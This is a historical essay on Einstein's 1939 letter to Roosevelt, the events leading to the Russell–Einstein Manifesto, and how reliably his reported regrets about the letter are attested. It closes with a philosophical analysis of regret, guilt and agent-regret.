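# Einstein's Regret over the 1939 Letter and the Dread in the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

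## Einstein, the 1939 letter and the bombs that followed

Albert Einstein (1879–1955), the physicist best known for the theory of relativity, signed two warnings about nuclear weapons, sixteen years apart. In a letter of 2 August 1939 he told President Franklin D. Roosevelt that uranium might make possible a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb, and he hinted that Germany had noticed. He later called signing that letter a mistake. The second warning was the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted and released in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories said that a war with hydrogen bombs risked "universal death". Einstein had agreed to sign it in April, a week before he died. Between the letter and the manifesto, the United States built the first atomic bombs, dropped two of them on Japanese cities, and tested a weapon about a thousand times more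 powerful.

### Fission and the summer of 1939

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron (an uncharged particle found in nuclei), it can split in two and release "an enormous amount of energy", according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project. If the splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, these can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn. In a large enough mass of uranium, this process can sustain itself as a chain reaction. Power stations use a slow, controlled chain reaction, while an atomic bomb uses a fast, uncontrolled one.

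Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had imagined such a reaction years earlier while crossing a street, as he recalls in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, but he knew of no element that would sustain one. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea. A few weeks later Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian at Princeton, told him what Hahn had found. Szilard tells the rest in his "Reminiscences", in *The Intellectual Migration*. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist then at Columbia University, put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent and thought it prudent to play down the possibility. Isidor Rabi, a Columbia colleague, objected that ten per cent is not remote if you may die of it. Szilard thought it prudent to assume that a chain reaction would happen. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented a gram of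 radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw in one afternoon that splitting uranium emits neutrons. He later wrote, "I knew that the world was headed for trouble."

Szilard wanted to keep the result from German scientists, but within weeks Frédéric Joliot, who would sign the manifesto in 1955, published the same finding with his group in Paris. In early July Szilard worked out that graphite might make a chain reaction work by slowing neutrons down so that uranium nuclei capture them more easily. He and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium ore from Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had vast quantities of it. They wanted someone to warn the Belgians against selling it, and Szilard remembered that Einstein knew the Belgian queen. The letter to Roosevelt grew out of this plan to warn Belgium.

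*Leo Szilard*, published by the US Department of Energy's OSTI, gives 16 July as the date Szilard and Wigner drove to Peconic, Long Island, where Einstein was spending the summer. They could not find his cabin and were about to turn back when a boy of seven or eight offered to show them the way. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard recalled that Einstein saw the implications quickly and, though he disliked the idea of writing to the queen of Belgium, was willing to write to a Belgian cabinet minister he knew. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) names the Belgian ambassador as the addressee and adds that Einstein dictated a first draft to Wigner.

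Szilard was uneasy about how little he and Wigner understood American government, so he asked around and found Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs told him to skip the government departments and have Einstein write to the President, and said he would deliver the letter himself. The FDR Presidential Library's *Einstein Letter* (2011) explains that Einstein suited the purpose because he already knew the Roosevelts and was internationally known. Szilard went back to Long Island, this time with Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, driving. Afterwards he sent Einstein a short draft and a long one because he was unsure how much a president would read about uranium, and Einstein signed the long one. Szilard was the main author, but Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, in a passage from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists'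 *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, describes Einstein as "deeply involved" in drafting and revising the text and in working out how it should reach Roosevelt.

### The letter and the Uranium Committee

Glenn Elert's collection, *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), gives the full text of the 1939 letter. Einstein called it "almost certain" that physicists could achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future, and "conceivable – though much less certain" that extremely powerful bombs would follow. He wrote that one such bomb, on a boat in a port, might destroy the whole port and some of the land around it, but might well be too heavy for an aircraft.

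His requests were modest, and he did not ask the government to build a bomb. He suggested that Roosevelt choose a person he trusted, perhaps without official standing, to keep government departments informed, attend to the supply of uranium ore, and speed up the university experiments with money from private donors and help from industrial laboratories. In the last paragraph, he explained the reason for haste. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Einstein linked this to Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, who worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American experiments.

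Sachs had the letter by mid-August. War broke out in Europe on 1 September, and he did not see Roosevelt until 11 October. By then Szilard, Wigner and Teller had agreed to give him two more weeks before they tried someone else. Accounts of the meeting differ. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Sachs read Einstein's letter aloud. According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, he read from his own covering letter and briefed the President on Einstein's main points, and Roosevelt stayed noncommittal until a second meeting over breakfast the next day. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also says that Sachs gave his own summary, covering electric power and medicine before bombs. In that version, Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up" and called to his aide, "This requires action!"

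Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, thanked Einstein on 19 October and told him that he had convened a board to investigate uranium. This was the Advisory Committee on Uranium. Its members were Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, one Army officer and one Navy officer, and scientists joined its meetings as guests. At the first meeting, on 21 October, the physicists meant to ask only for the government's blessing, which they hoped would help them raise private money, but the question of cost came up. Colonel Adamson, the Army officer, told them that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars, not weapons. Wigner answered, very politely, that in that case the Army's budget might be worth re-examining. Adamson said they could have the $2,000 they needed for graphite.

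According to Smyth, the committee's report of 1 November named both atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities and recommended obtaining 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The first transfer of money, $6,000, came in February 1940.

Szilard had not heard about it, and had heard nothing from Washington since the autumn. He visited Einstein in Princeton and proposed putting pressure on the government. He would submit a paper on how to set up a chain reaction in graphite and uranium, and let it be published unless the government asked him to withhold it and took some action of its own. Einstein wrote a letter to support this plan on 7 March 1940. Collections often list it as his second letter to Roosevelt, but he addressed it to Sachs, who forwarded it. Einstein reported that German interest in uranium had intensified since the war began, that the German authorities had taken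 over the Institute of Physics in Berlin for the work, and that Szilard's paper would soon be in print unless someone stopped it. On 25 April, just before the committee met again, he wrote another letter in favour of continuing the work "with greater speed and on a larger scale".

Einstein took little further part. In July 1940, Army Intelligence denied him a security clearance because it saw the left-leaning activist as a potential risk, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*. Late in 1941, Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, considered consulting Einstein about diffusion, a way of separating the form of uranium needed for a bomb, but decided against it. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), officials did not regard Einstein as politically reliable, and his approach to physics did not suit practical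 problems. The Army's own reasoning is harder to establish because the letter explaining it has disappeared from Einstein's FBI file, according to The History Reader's *Albert Einstein and the Atomic Bomb*. In March 1945, Einstein signed one more letter to Roosevelt, introducing Szilard, who wanted to discuss atomic policy with the President. Secrecy rules kept Szilard from telling Einstein about his work. Roosevelt died on 12 April, before the letter reached him.

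### "Father of the bomb"

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The American Museum of Natural History puts the dead in the two cities at about 200,000 by the end of the year. Within days of the bombings, the government released Smyth's account, which soon became known as the Smyth Report. Its first chapter starts from Einstein's formula for the equivalence of mass and energy, *E* = *mc*², and a later chapter mentions his letter. Wellerstein writes that many early copies also had a loose mimeographed copy of the letter slipped between the pages. He takes this as a kind of official self-justification, implying that no one could object to the bomb if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary. The motive is his inference, though the insertion was probably deliberate.

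*Time* magazine put Einstein on its cover on 1 July 1946, as the Navy prepared to test atomic bombs on old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The Science Museum Group's *Time Magazine from 1st July 1946* describes the cover as showing his face in front of a mushroom cloud with *E* = *mc*² written across it, and the caption "Cosmoclast Einstein", roughly "breaker of the universe". Inside, Time's *Science: Crossroads* (1946) conceded that he had not worked on the bomb but still called him its father, because his initiative had started American research and his equation had made the weapon theoretically possible. The magazine paraphrased the letter loosely, moving it from August to late 1939, after the invasion of Poland, and having Einstein warn that civilization would perish unless the United States began research on the bomb at once. It left out his qualification "much less certain".

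*Newsweek* followed in 1947 with an article headlined "The Man Who Started It All". *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb* (Lipscombe, 2019) cites the article for a remark Einstein made about the letter. Einstein kept rejecting the role the headline gave him. He said that he did not see himself as "the father of the release of atomic energy".

Einstein had a good case, at least about his physics. In his formula, a mass *m* is equivalent to an energy *E*, which is *m* multiplied by the speed of light squared. That multiplier is so large that one kilogram of matter, wholly converted, would yield 25 billion kilowatt-hours, which Smyth estimated was about two months' output of the American electric power industry in 1939. But the formula doesn't show how to convert mass into energy, or whether a way exists. Wellerstein compares its relevance to the bomb with that of Newton's laws to ballistic missiles.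 The discovery of fission came from laboratory work on radioactivity: James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in 1932, Fermi's experiments of about 1934, and the careful repetition of those experiments in Berlin by Hahn, Strassmann and the physicist Lise Meitner.

A bomb designer also doesn't need the formula to estimate the energy. The two main fragments of a split uranium nucleus are both positively charged, so they repel each other and fly apart at great speed. The energy of that electrical repulsion is essentially the same as the energy calculated from the mass that disappears. The motion of the fragments makes up about 80 per cent of the total. *E* = *mc*² is a concise way to account for the energy once somebody has discovered fission and measured the masses.

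### The hydrogen bomb and the Bikini test

The bombs of 1945 worked by fission alone. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its power from fusion, in which very light nuclei, usually heavy forms of hydrogen, join and release energy. Fusion requires extreme heat and pressure, so the weapon contains a fission bomb as its trigger. Hydrogen bombs can be made larger than pure fission bombs because designers can keep adding fusion fuel, whereas too much uranium or plutonium in one place starts a chain reaction prematurely. President Truman ordered work on the new weapon in January 1950, and the United States tested a large experimental device in 1952.

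On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo at Bikini. The planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Because the bomb stood on a coral reef, the explosion vaporized some ten million tons of sand, coral and water, according to the archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024).

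Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, explained to reporters on 31 March that a large explosion near the ground sucks up whatever lies beneath it (White House, *President Eisenhower's Press and Radio Conference*, 1954). The heavy particles drop quickly, and the wind carries the lighter ones away before they settle. After a nuclear explosion, many of these particles are radioactive, and this debris is called fallout. About five hours after Bravo, it began to fall as powder on Rongelap Atoll, where, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, many people took it for snow, played in it and ate it. The authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American personnel. Strauss told the reporters that the islanders seemed to him "well and happy". Some of the islands stayed uninhabitable for years.

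The world learned of the fallout through a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, or *Lucky Dragon*, which was about 80 miles east of the explosion. The ash reached it an hour and a half later. When the boat returned to the port of Yaizu on 14 March, the 23 men aboard and their catch of tuna were contaminated. The American authorities had called the test "routine", but the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* broke the story of the crew's radiation sickness, which became "a national obsession", according to the magazine *Distillations*. Strauss insisted that the boat must have been well inside the danger area. The National Security Archive places it 14 miles outside, and the US military later made the area ten times larger. Strauss also blamed a shift in the wind, but a 2013 US government study concluded that the volcanic character of the explosion had dumped the fallout nearby. One of the crew,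 Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver ailment that the radiation may have made worse.

At the same press conference, a reporter asked Strauss what a hydrogen bomb could do. He said it could be large enough "to take out a city". When pressed, he said this meant any city, including the New York metropolitan area. Newsweek's *Where Now, World?* (29 March 1954) had already opened with the thought that science had devised "the means of man's total destruction". India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill on nuclear tests. By July, a cannery on the American west coast had found radioactive tuna among its imports from Japan.

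Bertrand Russell (1872–1970), who would turn this alarm into the manifesto, was a British philosopher and logician. He had been jailed for campaigning against the First World War and had won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1950. He admired Einstein's physics, and Time's *Death of a Genius* quotes him calling relativity "probably the greatest synthetic achievement of the human intellect" to date.

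## What Einstein said about the letter, and how each remark is attested

In the ten years between Hiroshima and his death, Einstein discussed the 1939 letter with Szilard, *Newsweek*, two Japanese correspondents and the American chemist Linus Pauling, and he reportedly wrote about it to a colleague in Germany. The best-known remark, that signing the letter was his "one great mistake", comes from Pauling's note of a conversation. Einstein is more defensive in the texts that are certainly his own, where he mostly explains why he signed.

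The main collection of Einstein's statements about war and weapons is *Einstein on Peace* (1960), edited by Otto Nathan and Heinz Norden. According to a newspaper review, Papers Past's *Einstein, Man Of Peace*, the editors wrote only short introductions and a few remarks, and the rest of the 703 pages are Einstein's letters, speeches and press interviews. These are not equally good evidence, because a letter in his handwriting records the words he chose, while an interview depends on what a reporter took down. Many of the remarks in circulation have also passed through several later writers, who changed the words, the occasion or both.

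### Szilard's memory and the *Newsweek* interview

The earliest remark comes from Szilard, who recorded it in a draft typescript, now at UC San Diego, dated 18 April 1955, the day Einstein died. He recalls visiting Einstein in Princeton shortly after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They talked about the day on Long Island, six years earlier, when they had discussed what Einstein might write to the President. Einstein told him that "the ancient Chinese were right", because nobody can foresee the results of his actions. Szilard's heavy handwritten corrections make the next lines hard to read, but Einstein seems to have concluded that the only wise thing is to take no action at all.

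Szilard witnessed the conversation first-hand and had as much reason as anyone to remember it, but he was writing ten years later and may have remembered the saying as neater than it was. Einstein did not follow it himself. In the same draft, Szilard writes that Einstein, shortly before his death, feared that the United States might start an atomic war over the Formosa Strait, between Taiwan and mainland China. According to Szilard, Einstein wrote one more letter, hoping it might help to prevent a war over the islands of Quemoy and Matsu. Szilard said he was not at liberty to reveal who received the letter, what it said or how it was delivered.

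The remark from *Newsweek*'s article of March 1947 reached far more people. Einstein said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The defence news site 19FortyFive gives this wording and names *Newsweek* and the year. Time's *The Year of Dr. Einstein* has the same words but places them only "on another occasion". A shorter version stops at "I would have done nothing". In a third version, Einstein says that he "never would have moved a finger" had he known that the Germans would not succeed in constructing a bomb. CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets* (2019) credits this version to his 1950 book *Out of My Later Years*.

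These could be separate remarks, since Einstein must have faced the question often, or one remark that translators and copyists have altered. Later writers have misquoted even *Newsweek*'s headline, "The Man Who Started It All". Raab Collection's *Albert Einstein's Official Defense to the Japanese People*, a dealer's description of a document it sold, gives it as "Godfather of the Atomic Bomb", and Popular Science's *Einstein's letter to Japan about atomic bomb fails to sell at auction* gives it as "Godfather of the Atomic Age".

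The differences in wording matter a little. Doing nothing "for the bomb" could still have included warning the Belgians about their uranium, which was Szilard's original plan, while not moving a finger would presumably have ruled that out. But in every version Einstein described what he would have done if he had known something that nobody in America knew in 1939, so he was not saying that he should have acted differently on the information he had.

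Time also reports that after the war Einstein apologized in tears to Hideki Yukawa, a visiting Japanese physicist who later signed the manifesto. The magazine gives neither a date nor Einstein's words. If this happened, it shows how strongly he felt about the bombings, but he may have been apologizing more for what the United States had done to Japan than for a letter about uranium research.

### The essay for *Kaizo*

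Einstein wrote his fullest account for Japanese readers. In 1952, according to Raab Collection, publishers in Japan became free to print photographs of the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Katsu Hara, the editor of the magazine *Kaizo*, sent Einstein questions about the bomb. In the last one, Hara asked why Einstein did "co-operate with the production of the atomic bomb" although he knew its destructive power. Einstein had known the magazine since 1922, when its publisher brought him to Japan to lecture. He replied in German, knowing that *Kaizo* would publish his reply. Nathan and Norden comment that the questions "provoked Einstein into discussing, at greater length than he had ever done before," his part in the bomb.

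Einstein (1952), in *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project*, wrote that his part "consisted in a single act", signing a letter to Roosevelt that stressed the need for large-scale experiments to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible. He had been "well aware of the dreadful danger for all mankind" if the experiments succeeded. He signed because the Germans were probably working on the same problem and had a good chance of solving it. "I did not see any other way out," he wrote, "although I always was a convinced pacifist." He added that killing in war seemed to him no better than common murder.

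He then turned from the letter to war in general. He argued that as long as nations would not abolish war, they would feel forced to prepare for it with the most abominable weapons, for fear of falling behind. Campaigning against particular weapons was therefore hopeless, he thought, and only abolishing war would help. He ended by praising Gandhi, whose work for India's independence he took as proof that human will could overcome material power.

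No other remark about the letter is better attested than this one. The German draft, with Einstein's corrections, is in the Einstein Archive in Jerusalem. Einstein gave an English version early in 1953 to Herbert Jehle, a physicist and fellow pacifist who had been his student in Germany in the 1920s. He wrote "Einverstanden" (German for "agreed") at the foot of the typescript and signed it. Jehle published it that year in the newsletter of the Society for Social Responsibility in Science, and it also appeared in the magazine *New Outlook*. Most of this history comes from Raab Collection, which was selling Jehle's copy and so had a reason to stress its importance, but the wording is not in dispute.

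Popular Science dates the essay's publication in *Kaizo* to 1953, whereas Raab Collection places it in a special edition from 1952. Perhaps Popular Science confused the Japanese publication with the American one.

In his signed statement in *Kaizo*, Einstein understated his role by calling it "a single act". He signed further letters in March and April 1940 to keep the uranium work moving, and in the second he asked for it to expand. He may have confused the letters. In *Kaizo* he said he had stressed the need for large-scale experiments in the August 1939 letter. In the text printed by Letters of Note, he wanted to "speed up the experimental work" at universities but did not ask for large-scale experiments. His description fits the April 1940 letter better.

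The phrase "dreadful danger for all mankind" raises a similar doubt. The worst outcome Einstein described to Roosevelt in 1939 was the loss of a port and its surroundings. He may have feared for mankind then and left this out of a letter meant to interest a busy president. Or he may have read his later fears back into 1939 when he wrote the essay in 1952, shortly before or after the first hydrogen device exploded. The essay is excellent evidence of how he wanted to explain himself in 1952, but weaker evidence of what he thought in 1939.

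### The letters to Seiei Shinohara

The essay's mixture of pacifism and self-defence drew Einstein into an argument with Seiei Shinohara, a Japanese philosopher and translator who had studied in Germany and returned to Tokyo in 1947. In 1953 Shinohara wrote to Einstein to criticize his part in the development of nuclear weapons. DW's *Einstein Ambiguous About the Bomb* (2005) describes the reply, dated 23 June. Einstein wrote it by hand in German, without a greeting, on the back of Shinohara's typed letter. He said he had always condemned the use of the bomb against Japan but "could not do anything at all to prevent that fateful decision."

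Shinohara's widow, Nobuko, guessed that her husband had written in anger and Einstein had answered in annoyance. But the two men became friends and exchanged letters until July 1954. After Shinohara died in 2001, Nobuko kept the letters private until the summer of 2005, when she made them public for the sixtieth anniversary of the bombings. Nobody who heard the manifesto in 1955 could have read them unless Shinohara had shown them to others.

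In one of them, Einstein returned to his own phrase from *Kaizo* and pointed out that he had called himself a convinced pacifist, not an absolute one. He thought force was necessary against an opponent whose unconditional aim was "to destroy me and my people", so its use against Nazi Germany had been "justified and necessary". Popular Science quotes what is clearly the same passage as "an enemy unconditionally bent on destroying me and my people". Both are English versions of one German sentence, and the difference in wording is harmless, though readers could easily mistake them for two separate remarks.

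This distinction helps his case, but it fits poorly with the essay. If killing in war is no better than common murder, it is hard to see how a war against Germany could be justified and necessary. Einstein might have answered that such killing remains terrible even when the alternative is worse, but he did not say so in the essay, where "convinced pacifist" and "common murder" appear almost together. A reader in Japan had good reason to question him about it.

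In another letter, he told Shinohara it was a consolation that, with nuclear bombs in existence, "this time the deterrent effect will prevail" and international security would develop faster. He meant that fear of retaliation would hold governments back from war. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in *Kaizo* that preparing the worst weapons leads inevitably to war. The difference may be due to the audience, since he wrote the *Kaizo* piece for publication, as an argument for abolishing war, and the letter to a man who had accused him.

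One recollection contradicts what Einstein told Shinohara about Japan. In Stanford Magazine's *My Evening with Einstein*, a guest recalls that Einstein was eager to point out that he had approved of the bomb's use against the Japanese "as a military necessity", while holding to nonviolence as a principle. The guest admits to remembering little of another part of the conversation. Einstein may have told different people different things, or the guest may have confused his approval of the war with approval of the bomb. Einstein's handwritten words to Shinohara are better evidence than the guest's memory.

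### Pauling's note

Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who, like Einstein, opposed nuclear weapons, saw Einstein in November 1954 and recorded their talk in his diary. Oregon State University's *Activity Listings* (1954), a catalogue of Pauling's papers, includes a notice from Princeton University that he would give its Vanuxem Lectures from 15 to 18 November, so he had an ordinary reason to be in town. *Interrogating the legend of Einstein's "Biggest Blunder"* (2018) quotes the original diary entry, which is in indirect speech: "He said that he had made one great mistake". The mistake was signing the letter to Roosevelt "recommending that atom bombs be made".

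Shmoop's *Albert Einstein* prints a fuller version of the remark, which continues, "but there was some justification—the danger that the Germans would make them." Shmoop is a study guide for students and would be a poor authority on its own. But Einstein gave the same justification in *Kaizo*, so it would be strange if he had left it out when talking to a friend. In this version he both calls signing the letter a mistake and defends it, which is much closer to everything else he said about the letter.

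Most people who quote him leave the defence out. The Jerusalem Post's *How Dr. Einstein learned to stop worrying and love the bomb* puts a full stop after "be made". Raab Collection and Popular Science break off at the same point with three dots. The quotation has also changed in other ways:

- Pauling's "he" has become "I", so that a summary looks like a transcript of Einstein's speech. The words "in my life" have appeared as well.
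- Popular Science says that Einstein "wrote in his diary" about the mistake. The diary was Pauling's.
- Other popular accounts say that Einstein put it in a letter to Pauling. He said it to him in conversation.
- "One great mistake" has grown into "the greatest mistake" in the notes to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* and into the worst mistake of his life in Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*. 19FortyFive has him call the letter the greatest regret of his life.

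Pauling's note gives the gist of something Einstein said aloud, in the words of a man who agreed with him about the bomb. It is weaker evidence of Einstein's considered view than a letter or diary entry of his own, which he would have had time to weigh and correct.

Pauling's note is still fairly strong as a record of the gist. *Interrogating the legend* compares it with another famous confession, in which Einstein supposedly called a term he had added to his equations for the universe his "biggest blunder". That story came almost entirely from the physicist George Gamow, and nothing in Einstein's papers, letters or books supports it. Historians are wary of such stories because a secondary source can repeat something that nobody ever said. Pauling is also the only witness to the remark he reported, but he wrote it down at the time. The astrophysicist Mario Livio used his note as evidence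 against Gamow's story, since a scientist can presumably have only one biggest mistake. That argument takes the wording too literally, because people do not rank their mistakes consistently, and a blunder in cosmology is a different kind of mistake from a letter about a bomb.

The phrase "that atom bombs be made" in Pauling's note misdescribes the 1939 letter, in which Einstein asked for attention, uranium ore and support for experiments. Either Einstein spoke loosely fifteen years later, or Pauling compressed what he said. Many readers who know the quotation have never seen the letter, and the phrase makes the letter sound more like an order for a weapon than it was.

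The audience for the manifesto in July 1955 almost certainly did not know that Einstein had confessed to a mistake, so they probably did not see him as trying to make up for one. Pauling had heard the confession only eight months before. Oregon State University's *Ava Helen and Linus Pauling Papers*, an inventory of his archive, lists a Westinghouse diary for 1954, measuring 2.75 by 4.5 inches, among dozens of pocket notebooks in a drawer of his personal safe. If Pauling's note of the confession is in that diary, he had little room for more than a summary, and anyone else was unlikely to find it by accident.

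Press coverage after Einstein's death suggests the same. Lewine (1955), in *Einstein Provoked by 'Sense of Justice'*, surveyed his political stands for the Associated Press three days after he died. She described his part in getting Roosevelt to act and wrote that he, like many atomic scientists, felt "a keen responsibility to society" for the creation of the bomb. She reported that he was deeply troubled that the first use of atomic energy had been destructive. She also quoted his view that the discovery of chain reactions need not destroy mankind "any more than the discovery of matches." She did not report him calling the letter a mistake. One article's omission proves little, but a reporter writing on this subject that week is unlikely to have left out such a confession if she had known of it.

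It is unclear when Pauling first made the remark public. He could have told people privately at any time, and he was one of the manifesto's eleven signatories, so at least one living signatory knew what Einstein had said. The public could have known about the *Newsweek* interview, which was eight years old by then, and a few Americans might have seen the *Kaizo* essay in Jehle's newsletter. From these they would have learned that Einstein would not have got involved had he known Germany would fail to build a bomb, and that he had seen no other way out.

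### "Pandora's box"

The last remark reportedly comes from a letter of March 1955 to Max von Laue, a German physicist and old colleague of Einstein's. Vice's *Einstein's Letter to President Roosevelt* gives a long version without an addressee or date. In it Einstein says he signed a letter that Szilard had drafted because of the danger that Hitler might get the bomb first. He says that neither he nor Szilard would have "participated in opening this Pandora's box" if he had known that this fear was unjustified. He explains, "my distrust of governments was not limited to Germany."

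The first part repeats nearly every point of the *Newsweek* remark eight years later, which is some reason to believe that both are genuine. It also repeats the modest account of his role from *Kaizo*: he says he signed what Szilard had drafted, and doesn't mention his own first draft or his part in the revisions. The comment about governments is new, and suggests that in 1939 he already had doubts about what the American government might do with such a weapon but put them aside because Germany was worse. Like the "dreadful danger" in *Kaizo*, this comment may partly reflect hindsight, since in 1939 he proposed no limits on how Roosevelt might use a bomb.

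If the date is right, Einstein wrote this about four months after he spoke to Pauling and weeks before he agreed to sign the manifesto. It would then be his last known comment on the letter, and it repeats his earlier condition. In that case, he returned to his earlier explanations after telling Pauling about his "one great mistake", so that remark was not his final verdict. However, the attribution to von Laue needs to be checked against the German original, and an English text without a date or an addressee cannot establish the exact words.

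### Sayings without a source

Two other lines often appear in lists of Einstein's regrets. In the first, he says that if only he had known, he should have become a watchmaker. Today in Science History marks this as a misquotation, traces the usual citation to the *New Statesman* of 16 April 1965, ten years after his death, and quotes Ralph Keyes's verdict in *The Quote Verifier* (2006) that "Einstein said no such thing." The line may derive from a real remark. In 1954 Einstein wrote that if he were young again he would rather be a plumber or a peddler than a scientist, but he was protesting the treatment of intellectuals in the United States, not the bomb.

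In the second remark, he says that he could burn his fingers for having written to Roosevelt. It circulates without a date, an addressee or a witness. It does not appear among the quotations about Einstein and the bomb collected by Today in Science History, most of them with a source. That is weak evidence against it, since he may have said many things that nobody collected. But the remark remains unproven until somebody can point to a letter or a listener.

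| Date | Source | Wording | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Szilard's recollection, typed in April 1955 | "the ancient Chinese were right" | Fair: a first-hand witness, ten years later |
| March 1947 | *Newsweek* interview | "I would have done nothing for the bomb" | Good for the condition; the exact words vary |
| 1952 | *Kaizo* essay: German draft and signed English version | "a single act"; "I did not see any other way out" | High for the words; he understates his role |
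| 1953–54 | Letters to Shinohara, in German | Force against Nazi Germany was "justified and necessary" | High; English wording varies with the translator |
| November 1954 | Pauling's diary, in indirect speech | "one great mistake", with "some justification" | Good for the gist; one witness |
| March 1955 | Letter, reportedly to Max von Laue | "opening this Pandora's box" | Fair: it fits his other remarks, but the wording needs the original |
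| 1965 | *New Statesman*, the usual citation | He should have become a watchmaker | False |
| Undated | No known source | He could burn his fingers | Unproven |

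## Regret, guilt and responsibility

Einstein called signing the letter a mistake, but he kept explaining why he had signed it and why he had seen no alternative. Whether he contradicted himself depends on what he meant by "mistake". Someone who says "I regret it" may be admitting a wrong or only lamenting bad luck, and philosophers have separate names for these states of mind.

### Kinds of regret

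The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in his essay "Moral Luck", which Information Philosopher reproduces, gives the basic thought of all regret as "how much better if it had been otherwise". A person can think that about a wet summer or about a stranger's accident. The terms that matter for Einstein are narrower:

- Conditional regret has the form "had I known X, I would not have done it". It leaves open that the act was right on what the person then knew.
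- Unconditional regret has no such proviso. The person thinks that they should not have done it, even knowing only what they knew then.
- Remorse includes blame. The person accepts that they did wrong when they knew or should have known better, and takes on the task of making amends.
- Guilt, as a feeling, involves the same admission of wrongdoing, but the person dwells on themselves and what they deserve rather than on the act.
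- Agent-regret is the regret a person feels at having been a cause of harm, whether or not they were at fault.

Sussman (2014) distinguishes remorse from guilt in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* and points out that we criticize people for wallowing in guilt but not in remorse. Guilt can also mean being at fault, which a person can be without feeling anything.

Williams explains agent-regret with the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting beside him in the cab. People will try to comfort him by telling him it wasn't his fault, and they will be right to, but they would have doubts about a driver who agreed too readily. He may also want to do something for the family. To test what lies behind that wish, Williams suggests imagining that an insurer has already paid them. If this settles the driver's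 unease, he only wanted the family not to bear the cost. If he still feels that he has to do something himself, he feels agent-regret.

Sussman finds this puzzling because the driver seems to blame himself for something that nobody else who knew the same facts should blame him for. He still concludes that there are good reasons to consider agent-regret rational. In the standard examples, the person directly causes the harm, but *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* cites the philosopher David Enoch's suggestion that people often feel something similar when their country does something heinous.

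### Where Einstein's remarks belong

The *Newsweek* remark and the "Pandora's box" letter express conditional regret. In both, Einstein says he would not have become involved had he known that Germany would not get the bomb. By 1947 he did know, so he presumably wished he had not signed. The condition removes the blame, since he could not have known in 1939, but it does not weaken that wish.

In *Kaizo* Einstein hardly expresses regret about signing. He says that he saw no other way out, which is closer to what people feel after choosing the lesser of two evils. Williams has another well-known example of such a choice, in which an explorer called Jim must either shoot one innocent hostage or let soldiers kill twenty. *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* proposes the word "compunction" for what Jim would feel if he shot the hostage and still thought he had chosen rightly. He would wish that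 he had not been forced to act against his values, but not that he had chosen differently. Einstein's position, as a convinced pacifist asking a government to look into bombs, was similar but milder, since he was not killing anyone and did not know whether anyone would die.

Einstein's remark to Pauling is harder to classify, and Pauling's note is too short to settle what he meant. "One great mistake" sounds unconditional, but Einstein added that there was "some justification", which could mean enough justification or not quite enough. The word "mistake" is ambiguous too. Suppose a doctor prescribes a standard drug to a patient who turns out to have an allergy that no test could have detected. She might later call the prescription a mistake, meaning that the patient would have been better off without the drug, not that she had been careless. If Einstein used the word in this way, he told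 Pauling much the same as he had told *Newsweek*. If he meant that he should have known better, he was expressing unconditional regret and perhaps remorse.

Einstein's remark to Szilard about the ancient Chinese doesn't fit any of the types. If nobody can foresee the results of their actions, signing the letter was no more foolish than anything else he did, and he had no reason to regret it in particular.

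Einstein told Shinohara that he could not have prevented the bombing of Japan, which amounts to denying guilt. Yet he kept up the correspondence for another year, even though Shinohara had begun it by accusing him. Sussman describes a doctor who rightly neglects one patient in order to treat several others. She may still owe it to him to explain her choice and listen patiently, and she shouldn't take offence at his anger. Einstein's letters to Shinohara read more like such an explanation than like a guilty man's apology. If he did weep in front of Yukawa, that looks like agent-regret, or the related feeling Enoch describes, since Einstein's adopted country had dropped the bombs.

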